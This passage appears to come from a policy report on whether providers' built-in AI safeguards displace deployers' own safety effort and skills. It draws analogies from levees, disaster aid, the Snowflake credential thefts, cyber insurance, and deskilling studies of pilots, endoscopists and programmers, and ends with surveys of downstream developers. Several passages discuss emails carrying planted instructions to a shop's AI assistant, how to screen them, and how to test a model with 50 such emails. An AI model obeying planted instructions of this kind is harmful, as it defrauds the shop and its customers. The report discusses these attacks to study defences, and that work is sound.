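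People behind a new levee therefore need less protection against ordinary floods but still need some against rare ones. *Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023), a draft that had not yet been peer-reviewed, measured how flood insurance changes after a levee is built. Using 165 American levees with known completion dates, it compared each newly protected town with towns that would get a levee at least four years later, so that both groups needed levees. Before construction, the share of homes with flood insurance followed the same trend in both groups. In the three years afterwards, it fell by 1.6 percentage points from 8% in the newly protected towns. This is a drop of a fifth, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about two-fifths.

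The fall in insurance began with construction, before any change in price or rules, so households were responding to the levee itself. The price of federal flood insurance falls, and the rule that makes many mortgage holders buy it lapses, only if the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later certifies the levee, and most levees are never certified. Certification made little further difference, perhaps because the lower price attracted some buyers while the end of the requirement let others drop their insurance.

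Like the kitchenware shop's decision to cancel its screen, dropping insurance can be sensible when the risk falls but the price stays the same. Dropping it doesn't make a flood worse, but the household pays for more of the damage. Vinnakota and Ziff cite interviews and surveys in which homeowners misunderstood the risk that remains behind a levee, so some of them probably dropped insurance they would have wanted to keep. But 92% of homes had no policy to drop, which fits the raised-floor view of deployers better than the displacement view.

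Levees have a larger effect on how much people build. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect faded but lasted for decades. A deployer might respond similarly to a safer model by giving it riskier work, such as letting an assistant that used to answer questions about refunds start issuing them. The number of ways to fail could then increase while the deployer's safety budget stayed the same. The economic models of AI safeguards described earlier leave out this response.

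More building does not necessarily mean more flood damage. Suppose a floodplain has 1,000 similar homes and gains 20 a year without a levee or 30 a year with one. After 20 years, it has 1,400 homes without the levee or 1,600 with it. The levee raises total expected damage only if it reduces the expected damage to each home by less than an eighth. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* measures the growth of cities behind levees and acknowledges that this is different from the growth of risk.

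According to UC Davis, researchers estimating total harm found that the Sny levee system prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings behind the levees face a higher risk of damage than they would with no levee, because when a levee fails, it fails catastrophically. This can happen without anyone becoming careless, since a barrier that holds back many small floods can still let a big one through all at once. The levees also push some of the flood risk onto neighbouring land. If the buildings at higher risk are the newer ones, a kind of displacement adds to the harm, but the estimate does not separate this from the harm caused by the way levees fail.

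The people who decide to build are often not the ones who later get flooded. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), the UC Davis scientist Pinter criticised the levees around Natomas, a Sacramento neighbourhood, which he said were there to encourage construction. Developers profited, while residents and taxpayers took on the long-term risk. He did not object to levees that protect existing dense development, such as the city centre.

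Reducing government support has the opposite effect. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* studies the CBRS, an American programme that withdraws federal encouragement to build in designated coastal areas. Developers built less densely there, though some built in neighbouring areas instead, and flood damage fell. This is good evidence that builders respond to what the government protects or pays for.

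### Aid after the flood

Governments also give people aid after a disaster, and a household that expects aid may buy less insurance. Here aid and insurance cover the same failure, since both pay for damage from the same flood.

The United States has two main federal programmes for people whose homes a disaster has damaged: FEMA's Individual Assistance grants and low-interest loans from the Small Business Administration. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compared both with households' purchases of flood insurance from 2000 to 2011. A flood brings aid but also frightens people into buying insurance, which could hide any drop in purchases caused by the aid. The study therefore used a statistical method meant to isolate the part of the aid unaffected by such influences.

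The grants led people to buy less insurance. The R Street Institute's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance* reports, from an earlier version of the research, that people bought up to $6,000 less cover for every extra $1,000 in the average grant. Cover is the most a policy can pay out, and most policies never pay out their maximum, so losing $6,000 of cover is a smaller loss than losing $6,000 in cash. In Vinnakota and Ziff's data on areas with levees, the average policy provided about $271,000 of cover, so a $6,000 cut is about 2%. A loan should displace less insurance than a grant of the same size, because the household must repay it and so still bears most of the cost of the damage.

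Aid to local governments can have a similar effect. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) studied FEMA's Public Assistance grants, which pay to clear debris and repair infrastructure. Counties that received more of this money had a smaller share of households with flood insurance afterwards. The money did not go to households, so they may have bought less insurance because they came to expect government help after a flood.

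*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* finds the opposite. In counties with a federal payout, the number of flood policies rose by 5.2% the next year and their total value by 4.6%. The flood that led to the payout may explain some of the rise. So may the requirement that people who receive federal aid keep flood insurance, which Kousky (2016) points out in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*. This requirement could keep up the number of policies while people buy less cover on each. The two percentages are consistent with that, but they imply that cover per policy fell by only about 0.6%.

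None of these studies found that aid caused more flood damage. Aid moved some of the cost from households and their insurers to taxpayers, and households that had reduced their insurance had to pay for whatever the grants didn't cover.

### Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under an arrangement usually called shared responsibility. The provider secures the platform, including the buildings, the machines and the software that every customer uses. The customer secures its own use of the platform, including by controlling who has an account, what each account can access and how people log in. The kitchenware shop and its model provider divide their work similarly.

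In 2024, thieves exploited the customers' side of this division at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data. They used login details that malware had collected from computers Snowflake did not own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, and did not need to break into the platform itself. Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues* reports that Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigated the thefts, concluded that all of them resulted from customers' failure to control access properly and turn on multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough.

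Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that thieves might have reached their data. The thieves tried to extort money from many of the victims and to sell the stolen data (Infosecurity Magazine, *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*). The largest group affected had no dealings with Snowflake. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2024) reports that the breach at Ticketmaster, a Snowflake customer, affected an estimated 560 million people.

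Snowflake's own defences and the login check that customers did without protect against different failures. The platform cannot easily distinguish a thief with a valid password from the employee he stole it from, just as a model cannot easily distinguish a request for a phishing email from an ordinary request. Customers therefore had no financial reason to do without the login check, however good Snowflake's own security was.

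It is harder to say whether the platform made its customers careless. Some may have assumed that a reputable provider took care of logins, which would be displacement by mistake. Others may have put off a tedious job, as they would have on their own servers, particularly since much of the harm would fall on ticket buyers. Mandiant's explanation of how the thieves got in doesn't settle why the check was off. No one knows whether the same firms would have lost more or less data if they had kept it on their own machines.

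### What a safer default can change

By 11 June 2024, Snowflake was developing a plan to require multi-factor authentication, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2024). CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks* cited a report that the company would turn it on by default. Customers can switch off a default but not a requirement, though either change moves the decision from thousands of customers to the provider.

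An invented example shows why a default is unlikely to backfire. A platform has 1,000 customers, and in a typical year thieves steal a working password from 100 of them. If the second check is off by default and 30% of customers turn it on, thieves get into 70 accounts. If it is on by default and 90% leave it on, they get into 10. Customers might then become more relaxed about passwords. But thieves would have to steal passwords from more than 700 customers, seven times as many, before the new default did more harm than good. (A second check does not stop every thief, so the real margin would be smaller.)

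Most of the benefit goes to customers who had not turned on the login check themselves, so the default can displace little of their own care over logins. This is the most convincing case for the raised-floor view. The default works because a login check requires almost no knowledge of the customer's business. A cloud provider cannot set a default for which employees should see the payroll, just as a model provider cannot set one for the largest refund a shop should allow.

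### Insurance against cyberattacks

A firm can also insure itself against the cost of a cyberattack, including repairs, legal fees and lost business. But people whose data is stolen may still suffer uninsured losses.

Economic models differ on whether insured firms do less to protect themselves. In the model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance usually leads a firm to spend less on preventing a breach but more on limiting the damage after one. Boonen, Feng and Tong (2025) model firms whose computers can infect one another's, and find that security spending and insurance are complements.

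Even in the first model, total harm could rise or fall. Suppose a breach does $1 million of damage, or $600,000 if an insurer pays for a prompt response. An uninsured firm with a 10% chance of a breach each year has expected damage of $100,000. If insurance makes the firm careless enough to raise that chance to 15%, expected damage still falls, to $90,000. It would rise only if the chance of a breach exceeded about 17%. A model provider that helped its deployers respond to incidents could have a similar effect.

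Whether insured firms neglect their own security could depend on what insurers require of them. An insurer can refuse to cover a firm without multi-factor authentication, or charge it more, just as a home insurer can set terms based on a householder's locks. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the protection is in place. Erkan (2023), in *The Current State of Cyber Insurance and Regulation*, reviews the literature on insurance and moral hazard and concludes that governments have yet to adopt the regulation cybersecurity needs, so she does not expect the market to solve the problem alone.

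### How close each case is to AI deployment

The cases below run from the most to the least similar to AI deployment.

| Case | Who bore the loss | Did the two protections cover the same failure? | Did total harm rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Customers and the people in their data | No: platform security does not stop a thief with a valid password | Unknown |
| Levees | Residents and taxpayers, seldom developers | Partly: levees stop common floods and insurance also covers rare ones | Probably not overall; yes for some buildings |
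| Deposit insurance | Other banks, then depositors when the state funds failed | Partly: insurance repays losses and prevents runs, while depositors' scrutiny discourages risky lending | Very probably in the American states; disputed across countries |
| Cyber insurance | The firm, its insurer and the people in its data | No: security prevents attacks and insurance pays afterwards | Unknown |
| Disaster aid | Taxpayers and households with too little cover | Yes | No sign of it; costs moved |

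A customer of the cloud platform Snowflake is in almost the same position as an AI deployer. Each rents a platform that it did not build and cannot inspect closely, and the provider can change the settings for everyone at short notice. Only the customer can put some protections in place, and many of the people harmed by a mistake have no contract with either company.

Levees are the second-closest comparison because they work similarly to AI safeguards, although the people involved are less similar. Levees stop frequent, minor harm but leave rare, severe harm, just as a model's training may stop crude attacks and miss a clever one. A property developer who builds houses on newly protected land resembles an AI deployer more than a household that drops its insurance does, because the developer makes a commercial decision and passes the remaining risk to whoever buys the houses. But levees are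 static and, unlike AI safeguards, don't face attackers looking for weak points.

Banks respond to incentives much as other companies do, and the insured banks of the 1910s competed for customers while other people carried much of the risk. Deposit insurance ranks third because a promise to repay depositors gives them a much stronger reason to stop monitoring their bank than a safeguard that only makes failure less likely. The large effects that Calomiris and Jaremski found are therefore probably an upper limit for deployers' customers. Cyber insurance covers firms similar to deployers, but it too pays after the harm, and its price can depend on the firm's own care. Disaster aid is the least similar because it compensates households for a natural event that their carelessness did not cause.

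The best evidence comes from the cases less similar to AI deployment. Calomiris and Jaremski studied thousands of banks, with two comparison groups and laws that took effect at different times. The evidence on cloud accounts is an investigation of one set of thefts, with no comparison group. We would learn more about AI deployers from a study of firms' login settings before and after they moved their data to a cloud platform than from another study of banks.

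## Whether skills fade when others provide the protection

Banks that ran down their cash after joining a deposit fund still knew how to rebuild it but had less reason to. A deployer, by contrast, may no longer know how to protect its customers, even if it wants to and has the money. The economic models of AI safeguards don't include this loss of skill.

A deployer can lose a skill or never develop it. The engineer who built the kitchenware shop's screen for planted instructions might spend two years on other work and then be unable to rebuild it for a new model. A shop that opened after the provider had improved its model may never have employed anyone who could build a screen. Either shop may be unable to tell whether the provider's latest model resists planted instructions as well as the previous one did. This matters most to a deployer that buys all its protection, because buying is sensible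 only for a firm that can judge what it is getting.

### Bainbridge's argument

All of these worries appear in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about automatically controlled industrial plants. Designers who thought human operators unreliable automated as much as they could. This left operators with the remaining tasks, usually watching the system and taking over when it failed.

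An operator takes over from an automated system only when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual despite having had little practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the controls. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

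Many of those who monitored automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were relying on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. She argued that people develop such knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. People taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it.

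Bainbridge thought that judging the system was harder still. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer makes decisions faster than she can and takes more into account, so at best she can decide whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An employee who approves refunds all day has the same difficulty if the shop's AI assistant gets only one in a thousand wrong. Her skill may be intact, but she has fewer errors to notice as the model improves.

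Bainbridge noted the irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

Her paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly any skill fades. It also concerns plant operators who must act within minutes, whereas a deployer can often switch off a refund tool and take a week to investigate and find help.

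### What airline pilots forgot

Aviation researchers have tested the argument more directly. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

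Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly regularly. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which works out which control movements to make. Even so, the pilots' handling held up fairly well. On the approach to landing without either aid, they never strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude and missed only three of 48 assigned speeds.

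The pilots did much worse at navigation. A computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next stage of the route, and none of the pilots had recently practised without it. Almost all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

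The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 followed the faulty one more than 300 feet off course. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the faults much more reliably than they dealt with them. A deployer's staff could have the same weakness if they see refunds climbing on a chart but don't know how to trace the cause to a courier's email.

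The experiment did not test the pilots at an earlier date, and it had no comparison group that flew without automation. All 16 said they had received considerable training in the older navigation method, so skill loss is the natural explanation for their errors, but some may never have been good at it. The airspeed failure would probably be difficult for any pilot. The 1971 study, which tested people before and after, makes the pattern more believable.

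Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The more often a pilot's mind wandered, the more navigation errors the pilot made, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in performance. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow closely what the computer is doing. That may be right, but inattentive people might make more errors regardless of what they had practised.

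Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in airline training handled the failures no better than those who had not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. A deployer that reruns last year's list of attacks against each new model could be similarly unprepared for unfamiliar ones.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI itself causes people to lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as she looks.

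Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the system arrived with examinations in the three months after, on days when it was switched off. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This six-point drop has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

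The days without AI were chosen by date, but the main comparison is between two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients in the second period could have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors could have looked less carefully because they were busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

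One of the study's less prominent figures makes these explanations more plausible. On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is still below the 28.4% that the same doctors achieved before they had it. If the AI helped them and nothing else had changed, that rate should have risen. Either their own search had deteriorated by more than the AI could restore, or the second group of patients had less to find. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance.)

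The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any loss may have been limited to less dangerous growths. The fall was largest at the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones.

Other doctors objected to the interpretation. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may focus instead on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. The letter writers consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend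 regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

If the fall was real, it also affects how researchers should test safeguards. Researchers who ran a trial only in the second period would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and concluded that the AI helped, although both figures were below the starting rate. Similarly, someone who measures a built-in safeguard by switching it off for a week would overstate its benefit if deployers had let their own protections lapse while it was on.

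### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial reported a different result in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but neither they nor the more experienced doctors changed significantly between the first period and the last.

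| Doctors | Comparison | Detection without AI, earlier | Detection without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Before AI arrived, and on AI-free days while it was in use | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Before AI arrived, and after its removal | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Before AI arrived, and after its removal | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count examinations that found at least one adenoma or cancer, while the Norwegian figures count those that found a polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian trial could have missed a decline that affected only small growths. The trial's results are also less conclusive than they appear in the table. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last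 period. Their group had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be true. The Polish doctors kept switching between working with AI and without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly on days without the AI, then recover her old habits once it is gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit but kept the underlying skill.

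Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. Their hospital in Japan had AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did, but for three years instead of three months. Doctors who began with high detection rates kept them in the rooms without AI. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers say that studies differ too much in length, patients and methods for a firm conclusion.

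Experienced people can lose mental skills they never use, as the pilots did. The colonoscopy research has not yet shown that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in people who still sometimes do the work by hand.

### People who were still learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were learning a new skill, unlike the pilots and senior doctors, who had theirs before the machine arrived. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone completed the same short coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

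The group with AI averaged 50%, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own, which probably taught them how. An engineer whose model resists every hostile email similarly misses practice in dealing with failures.

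Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, learned much more than those who let it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so those who learned more may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz covered one library and came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show how the two groups would have compared after a year.

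*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without help, then with AI assistance available on request, then without help again. Their unaided skill improved less when the assistance replaced their own reasoning. Here too, participants chose when to ask for help, and those who found the puzzles hardest may have asked most.

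In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that a programmer who lets AI replace practice can produce the same work as one who uses it to practise more, although only the second is becoming a better programmer. To distinguish them, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without any enforced limit on AI, and linked them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with those contests admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it to replace practice.

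*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data are much better at recording how people use the abilities they already have than whether newcomers are gaining them. It reviews experiments in which AI repeatedly improved immediate performance but left later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how people interacted with the AI. Employers, regulators and survey researchers may therefore see skilled work and wrongly infer that the person who produced it is skilled. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

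### Buying work that one can still judge

Researchers on outsourcing have asked what happens to a company's expertise when it pays others for work it used to do itself. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, and that much of this knowledge comes from doing its own research. On that view, a firm that hands over all its safety work would gradually get worse at judging the firms it hires.

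Firms don't always lose their skills when others take over the work. *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) examines aircraft engine manufacturers that bought in parts of their control systems. The manufacturers kept up their knowledge of technology they no longer made because they had to fit the parts together and cope when one changed faster than the rest. They paid for more expertise than production alone required. An engine maker that got this wrong could lose its business, so it had a stronger incentive to keep its expertise than most AI deployers have.

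Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), allows companies licensed to run nuclear sites to hire contractors for safety work, but requires them to remain "intelligent customers", with enough expertise of their own to specify, oversee and judge that work. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is the guide for assessing whether a licensee meets this standard.

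Suppose a licensee hires an engineering firm to calculate whether a cooling pump would survive an earthquake. Someone on the licensee's staff has to recognise that the calculation is needed, state how strong an earthquake to assume and decide what counts as survival. Staff also have to follow the work closely enough to question a doubtful assumption. When the report arrives, the licensee must review it on technical grounds and decide whether to accept it, even if the contractor has a good reputation. The licensee remains responsible for safety if the contractor is wrong.

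The rule also affects staffing. A licensee must have adequate staff and must assess changes to its organisation that could affect safety before making them, so it can't cut a safety post just because nothing has gone wrong recently. Under the industry guide *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), licensees define their nuclear activities, then identify which capabilities are core and which they outsource. Qualified people must manage the baseline, which is a record of the posts and skills the site needs. ONR has separate guidance on the "design authority", the part of a licensee that keeps detailed knowledge of the plant's design, and on its relationship to the intelligent customer.

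Regulators made the rule because they took the danger seriously, but we can't infer from it how often outsourcing destroys expertise or how well the rule prevents that. Nuclear licensees are also few, large and closely inspected, and they can ask to see a contractor's calculations, whereas the kitchenware shop can't inspect how its provider trained the model.

The shop can test how the model behaves, but even a simple test takes some skill to interpret. Suppose the shop writes 50 emails with planted instructions and the new model resists them all. At the usual 95% level of confidence, this rules out only a failure rate above about 6%, but an inexperienced manager might conclude that the model is safe. To confirm a provider's claim that the model fails 1% of the time, the shop would need about 300 emails in a row without a failure. Neither test allows for a real attacker, who would keep changing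 his emails until one worked.

### Why deployers are more likely never to learn

None of this research studied AI deployers. Most of them probably never had the skills that a built-in safeguard might erode, so they are more likely to fail to acquire those skills than to lose them. This is an inference from deployers' short experience. Few companies had put a large language model in front of customers before 2023, whereas the pilots had thousands of hours of experience and the Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years. A company that began with a well-protected model resembles the programmers who first used Trio with help from an AI assistant.

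Large firms are the main exception. A bank or a social media company may have employed specialists in fraud or content moderation for decades, and those people could lose their skills if the company relied on its model provider. But staff who manage permissions and logs for the company's other software will keep practising those skills whatever the model does. Attacking a language model and working out why the attack succeeded are skills with fewer other uses, so staff are more likely to lose them and less likely to learn them through other work.

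Deployers may learn even less from built-in safeguards than users learned from the AI assistants in these experiments. The programmers could read the AI's code and ask about it, and the endoscopists could see the marker on the screen, but a deployer sees nothing when a model silently ignores a planted instruction. However, a safeguard that keeps a new product running gives its maker time to learn other parts of the job, and without it some start-ups would have closed before they learned anything. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

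A skill that never developed is also harder to detect than one that faded, because there is no earlier, higher score to compare with. A study like the Polish one would show no change. Researchers would have to compare deployers that have strong built-in safeguards with deployers that have weak ones, as they would to detect displaced effort. They would need to turn those safeguards off and give staff in both groups the same attack to diagnose. Surveys that ask deployers about their current skills can't replace this test.

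Nor does missing skill always mean more harm. Suppose that a shop which had learned to protect itself would suffer 5 frauds a year with no built-in safeguard, while a shop that never learned would suffer 20. With the safeguard, the second shop suffers only 2. If the safeguard is out of action for a fraction t of the year, because the provider has changed the model or the shop has moved to another, the unskilled shop suffers

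2(1 − t) + 20t = 2 + 18t frauds.

That exceeds 5 only if t is more than a sixth, or two months a year. So for ordinary refund fraud, the shop that never learned the skill is probably better off with the safeguard than it would have been with the skill alone. The calculation assumes that losses build up evenly over time, so it would be badly wrong for an agent that could empty the shop's bank account within hours of the safeguard failing.

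## What AI deployers do in practice

In 2023, David Widder and Dawn Nafus reported on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, because they lacked the authority or knowledge, or because they saw the questions as work for someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

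The theory of diffused responsibility predicts attitudes like these, but the attitudes don't show that built-in safeguards are the cause. The interviews took place when models generally came with fewer protections. If engineers already left safety to others, built-in safeguards did not start the habit, though they may have made it easier to defend. Some of the engineers also made components for others to use, and when they leave safety to the next firm in the chain, they are relying on the deployer, not the provider.

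### Sixteen interviews, a survey and a list of incidents

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on 16 interviews with people who build software on models that someone else has trained. The researchers interviewed 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users they wrote to and five developers from their own network, then discarded two interviews as unhelpful. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered choosing a model, developing and testing the product, and releasing and maintaining it.

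The researchers used the interview answers to write a questionnaire and recruited 130 IT workers through Prolific, a website that finds people for surveys. They kept 86 responses after checking each person's experience, project description and attention. They also sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, by type of failure. Only about a tenth of the interviewees and survey participants worked on systems that could kill someone or seriously damage property or the environment.

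The table shows how many interviewees mentioned each step and its average survey score. A score of 1 means "I don't do this at all", and 4 means the developer treats the step as critical.

| Step | Interviewees who mentioned it, of 16 | Survey average, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a model** | | |
| Read about the model's risks | 5 | No score |
| Examine the data behind it | 3 | No score |
| Work out what is sensitive for the product's users | 3 | No score |
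| **Developing and testing** | | |
| Test for failures | 14 | 3.07 |
| Adjust the model or system and test again | 11 | 3.04 |
| Build a set of test cases | 10 | 3.01 |
| Improve the quality of training data | 9 | 3.25 |
| Filter inputs and outputs | 7 | No score |
| **After release** | | |
| Collect users' feedback | 9 | 2.86 |
| Monitor inputs and outputs | 7 | No score |
| **Throughout** | | |
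| Keep documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| Consult colleagues and experts | 9 | 3.09 |

Developers seem to do least at the start, when they choose a model. Gao and colleagues conclude that practice at this stage is often inadequate, but the evidence is thinner than for the later stages. Five of the 16 developers interviewed mentioned reading about a model, but the interviews were open conversations, so others may have done so without mentioning it. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

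In their survey, Gao and colleagues asked only about steps that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. This excluded all the steps at model selection, as well as filtering and monitoring. The study therefore has no survey figures on the deployer safeguards most likely to be displaced, including filters, which are among the protections a provider can most directly replace.

The scores also depend on what each person counts as doing a step. One interviewee tested a model by picking questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. Another ran automatic scoring for privacy problems and sent doubtful cases to human reviewers. Both could truthfully report that they test regularly, and so could the owner of the kitchenware shop if they had typed in a few rude messages before launch.

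Survey participants tested more often for bad behavior by the model, such as biased or false replies, than for misuse by the product's users (3.22 against 2.94). They tested for problems with data about as rarely as for misuse (2.95). Failures in the model's replies may be the easiest to test for. Deployers might instead be leaving misuse to providers, who direct much of their safety training at it, but that would not explain the result for data, because providers do little to protect the data that deployers collect.

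Misuse deserves more attention than it gets. Malicious use featured in 28% of the incidents, but only five interviewees raised it as a concern. Irresponsible or unintended use featured in 31%, and only six interviewees raised it. Half of the incidents involved an unreliable model, such as a driving system that went through red lights. An incident could fall into several categories. The database doesn't record what protections each deployer had, and it leaves out products that never made the news, so it can't show whether deployers with better-protected models had more or fewer failures.

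### Trusting the supplier

Half of the interviewees relied in some way on other companies to prevent failures, and a quarter relied on popular models, datasets or software libraries. Gao and colleagues group these answers under "relying on external parties and resources", which covers several different practices. Some developers trusted a model because of its maker's reputation. Some used a supplier's ready-made process, such as an automated pipeline for collecting data. One trusted Hugging Face's safetensors file format to reduce the risk of attack.

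The safer file format is a good example of harmless substitution. Model files in some older formats can carry hidden malicious code, and another interviewee recommended inspecting files by hand for it. A developer who downloads a file in the safer format can skip most of that inspection with little loss, and she probably faces less risk than before.

Trust in a reputation is harder to justify. An open-source developer observed that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". This is the clearest statement in the study of what the displacement view predicts. However, the developer had 15 years' experience in software and only one in deep learning, so they may not have been in the habit of checking models before they relied on Meta's reputation. Gao and colleagues did not ask what people would have done with a model from a maker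 they did not trust.

Of the 16 developers, 14 tested for failures and eight relied on other companies, so at least six did their own testing despite relying on other companies. That reliance could still have made their testing less thorough, which counting steps can't show.

### Other reasons for weak practice

Developers also had other reasons for doing less than they should. Between 64% and 87% of survey respondents agreed with each obstacle the researchers listed. More than four-fifths said they had too few staff, and 86% cited gaps in technical knowledge. The staff shortage and poor documentation of models and datasets tied for the highest average score, 4.26 out of 5. The ranking means little because most respondents agreed with each obstacle, but the interviews give more concrete examples. One developer worked at a small company without a big budget, and another had no safety specialist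 to ask.

Unclear guidance was a problem even for developers who wanted to follow the rules. One was not allowed to use an "untrusted third-party library", but nobody had defined "untrusted", so the team sometimes decided for itself. Another could not find an agreed practice for monitoring a product after release. In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed that policies were hard to interpret.

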